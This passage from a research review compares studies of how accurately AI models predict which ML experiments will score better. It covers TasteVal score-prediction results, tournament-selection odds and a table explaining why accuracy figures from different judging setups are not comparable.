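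The full runs used different tasks and a different model from the 1,000 pairs, so the 78.5% accuracy can't directly explain the 0.729. But even modest accuracy in each comparison can make a tournament better than a random pick, which would choose the best of 15 candidates about 7% of the time. If the best candidate has a 67% chance of winning each comparison, it wins all four rounds about 20% of the time. At 78.5%, it wins all four about 38% of the time.

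### Predicting the score itself

Foster and colleagues asked their models only which candidate was better because the models were unreliable at predicting actual scores. Jaffe and Sherburn measured score prediction, the harder skill, in TasteVal, their test of how well models design experiments. Models read a planned experiment and the results of earlier ones, then predicted the planned experiment's score. The prediction error is divided by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Always predicting the previous score gives an error of 0.61, and randomness in training and scoring limits the lowest possible error to about 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. The agents in Kanke's study could also partly predict which of their own experiments would meet their thresholds.

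TasteVal also gives a little evidence on how original successful experiments are. A model judge found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 model submissions it examined, or in the human experts' submissions, so the tasks may reward skilful combinations of known methods.

The models depended partly on knowing the scoring rule. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four tasks, two models became roughly half as efficient, though four tasks are too few to establish the size of the effect.

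### Why measured results and expert preferences don't compare

These accuracy figures aren't comparable with the 60% that Claude Fable 5 scored on expert preferences in TASTE, because the judges were answering different questions.

| Study | What the judge compares | What decides the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Descriptions of two published methods | Which won on more benchmarks | 77%, right in both orders |
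| Mule and colleagues | Descriptions of two published methods | Which scored higher on one benchmark | 77%, right in both orders |
| Foster and colleagues, reading only | Two changes to a program, with code and earlier scores | Which led to the better test score | 65–67% |
| Foster and colleagues, with pilots | The same, with pilot results | Which led to the better test score | 79–84% |
| Baig and colleagues | Two proposals of 200 to 250 words | Which one a confident expert preferred | 60% |

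The highest realistic score differs between studies. Other experts would agree with the preferences in TASTE an estimated 77% of the time, so even an excellent judge might score well below 100%. Measured results are less noisy than expert preferences, especially after Foster and colleagues removed the near-ties.

The scoring rules differ as well. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), the best of 14 models chose correctly between two ways to continue a research or engineering task 59.7% of the time, where an answer counted only if the model chose correctly with the options shown in both orders. Baig and colleagues averaged over the two orders to get Fable 5's 60%, a method that would have given the model in *The Tasteful Agent* a higher score.

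The largest difference is that a benchmark score shows which of two methods works better on a problem someone has already chosen, while an expert comparing safety proposals also considers whether the problem is worth solving. No score in these studies measures that, so a model could predict results very well and still be a poor guide to what a laboratory should work on.

The experts in Wen and colleagues' study predicted which idea would score higher, but nobody asked them which one they would rather see funded. Asking the same people both questions about the same ideas would show how much their preferences depend on what they expect to work.
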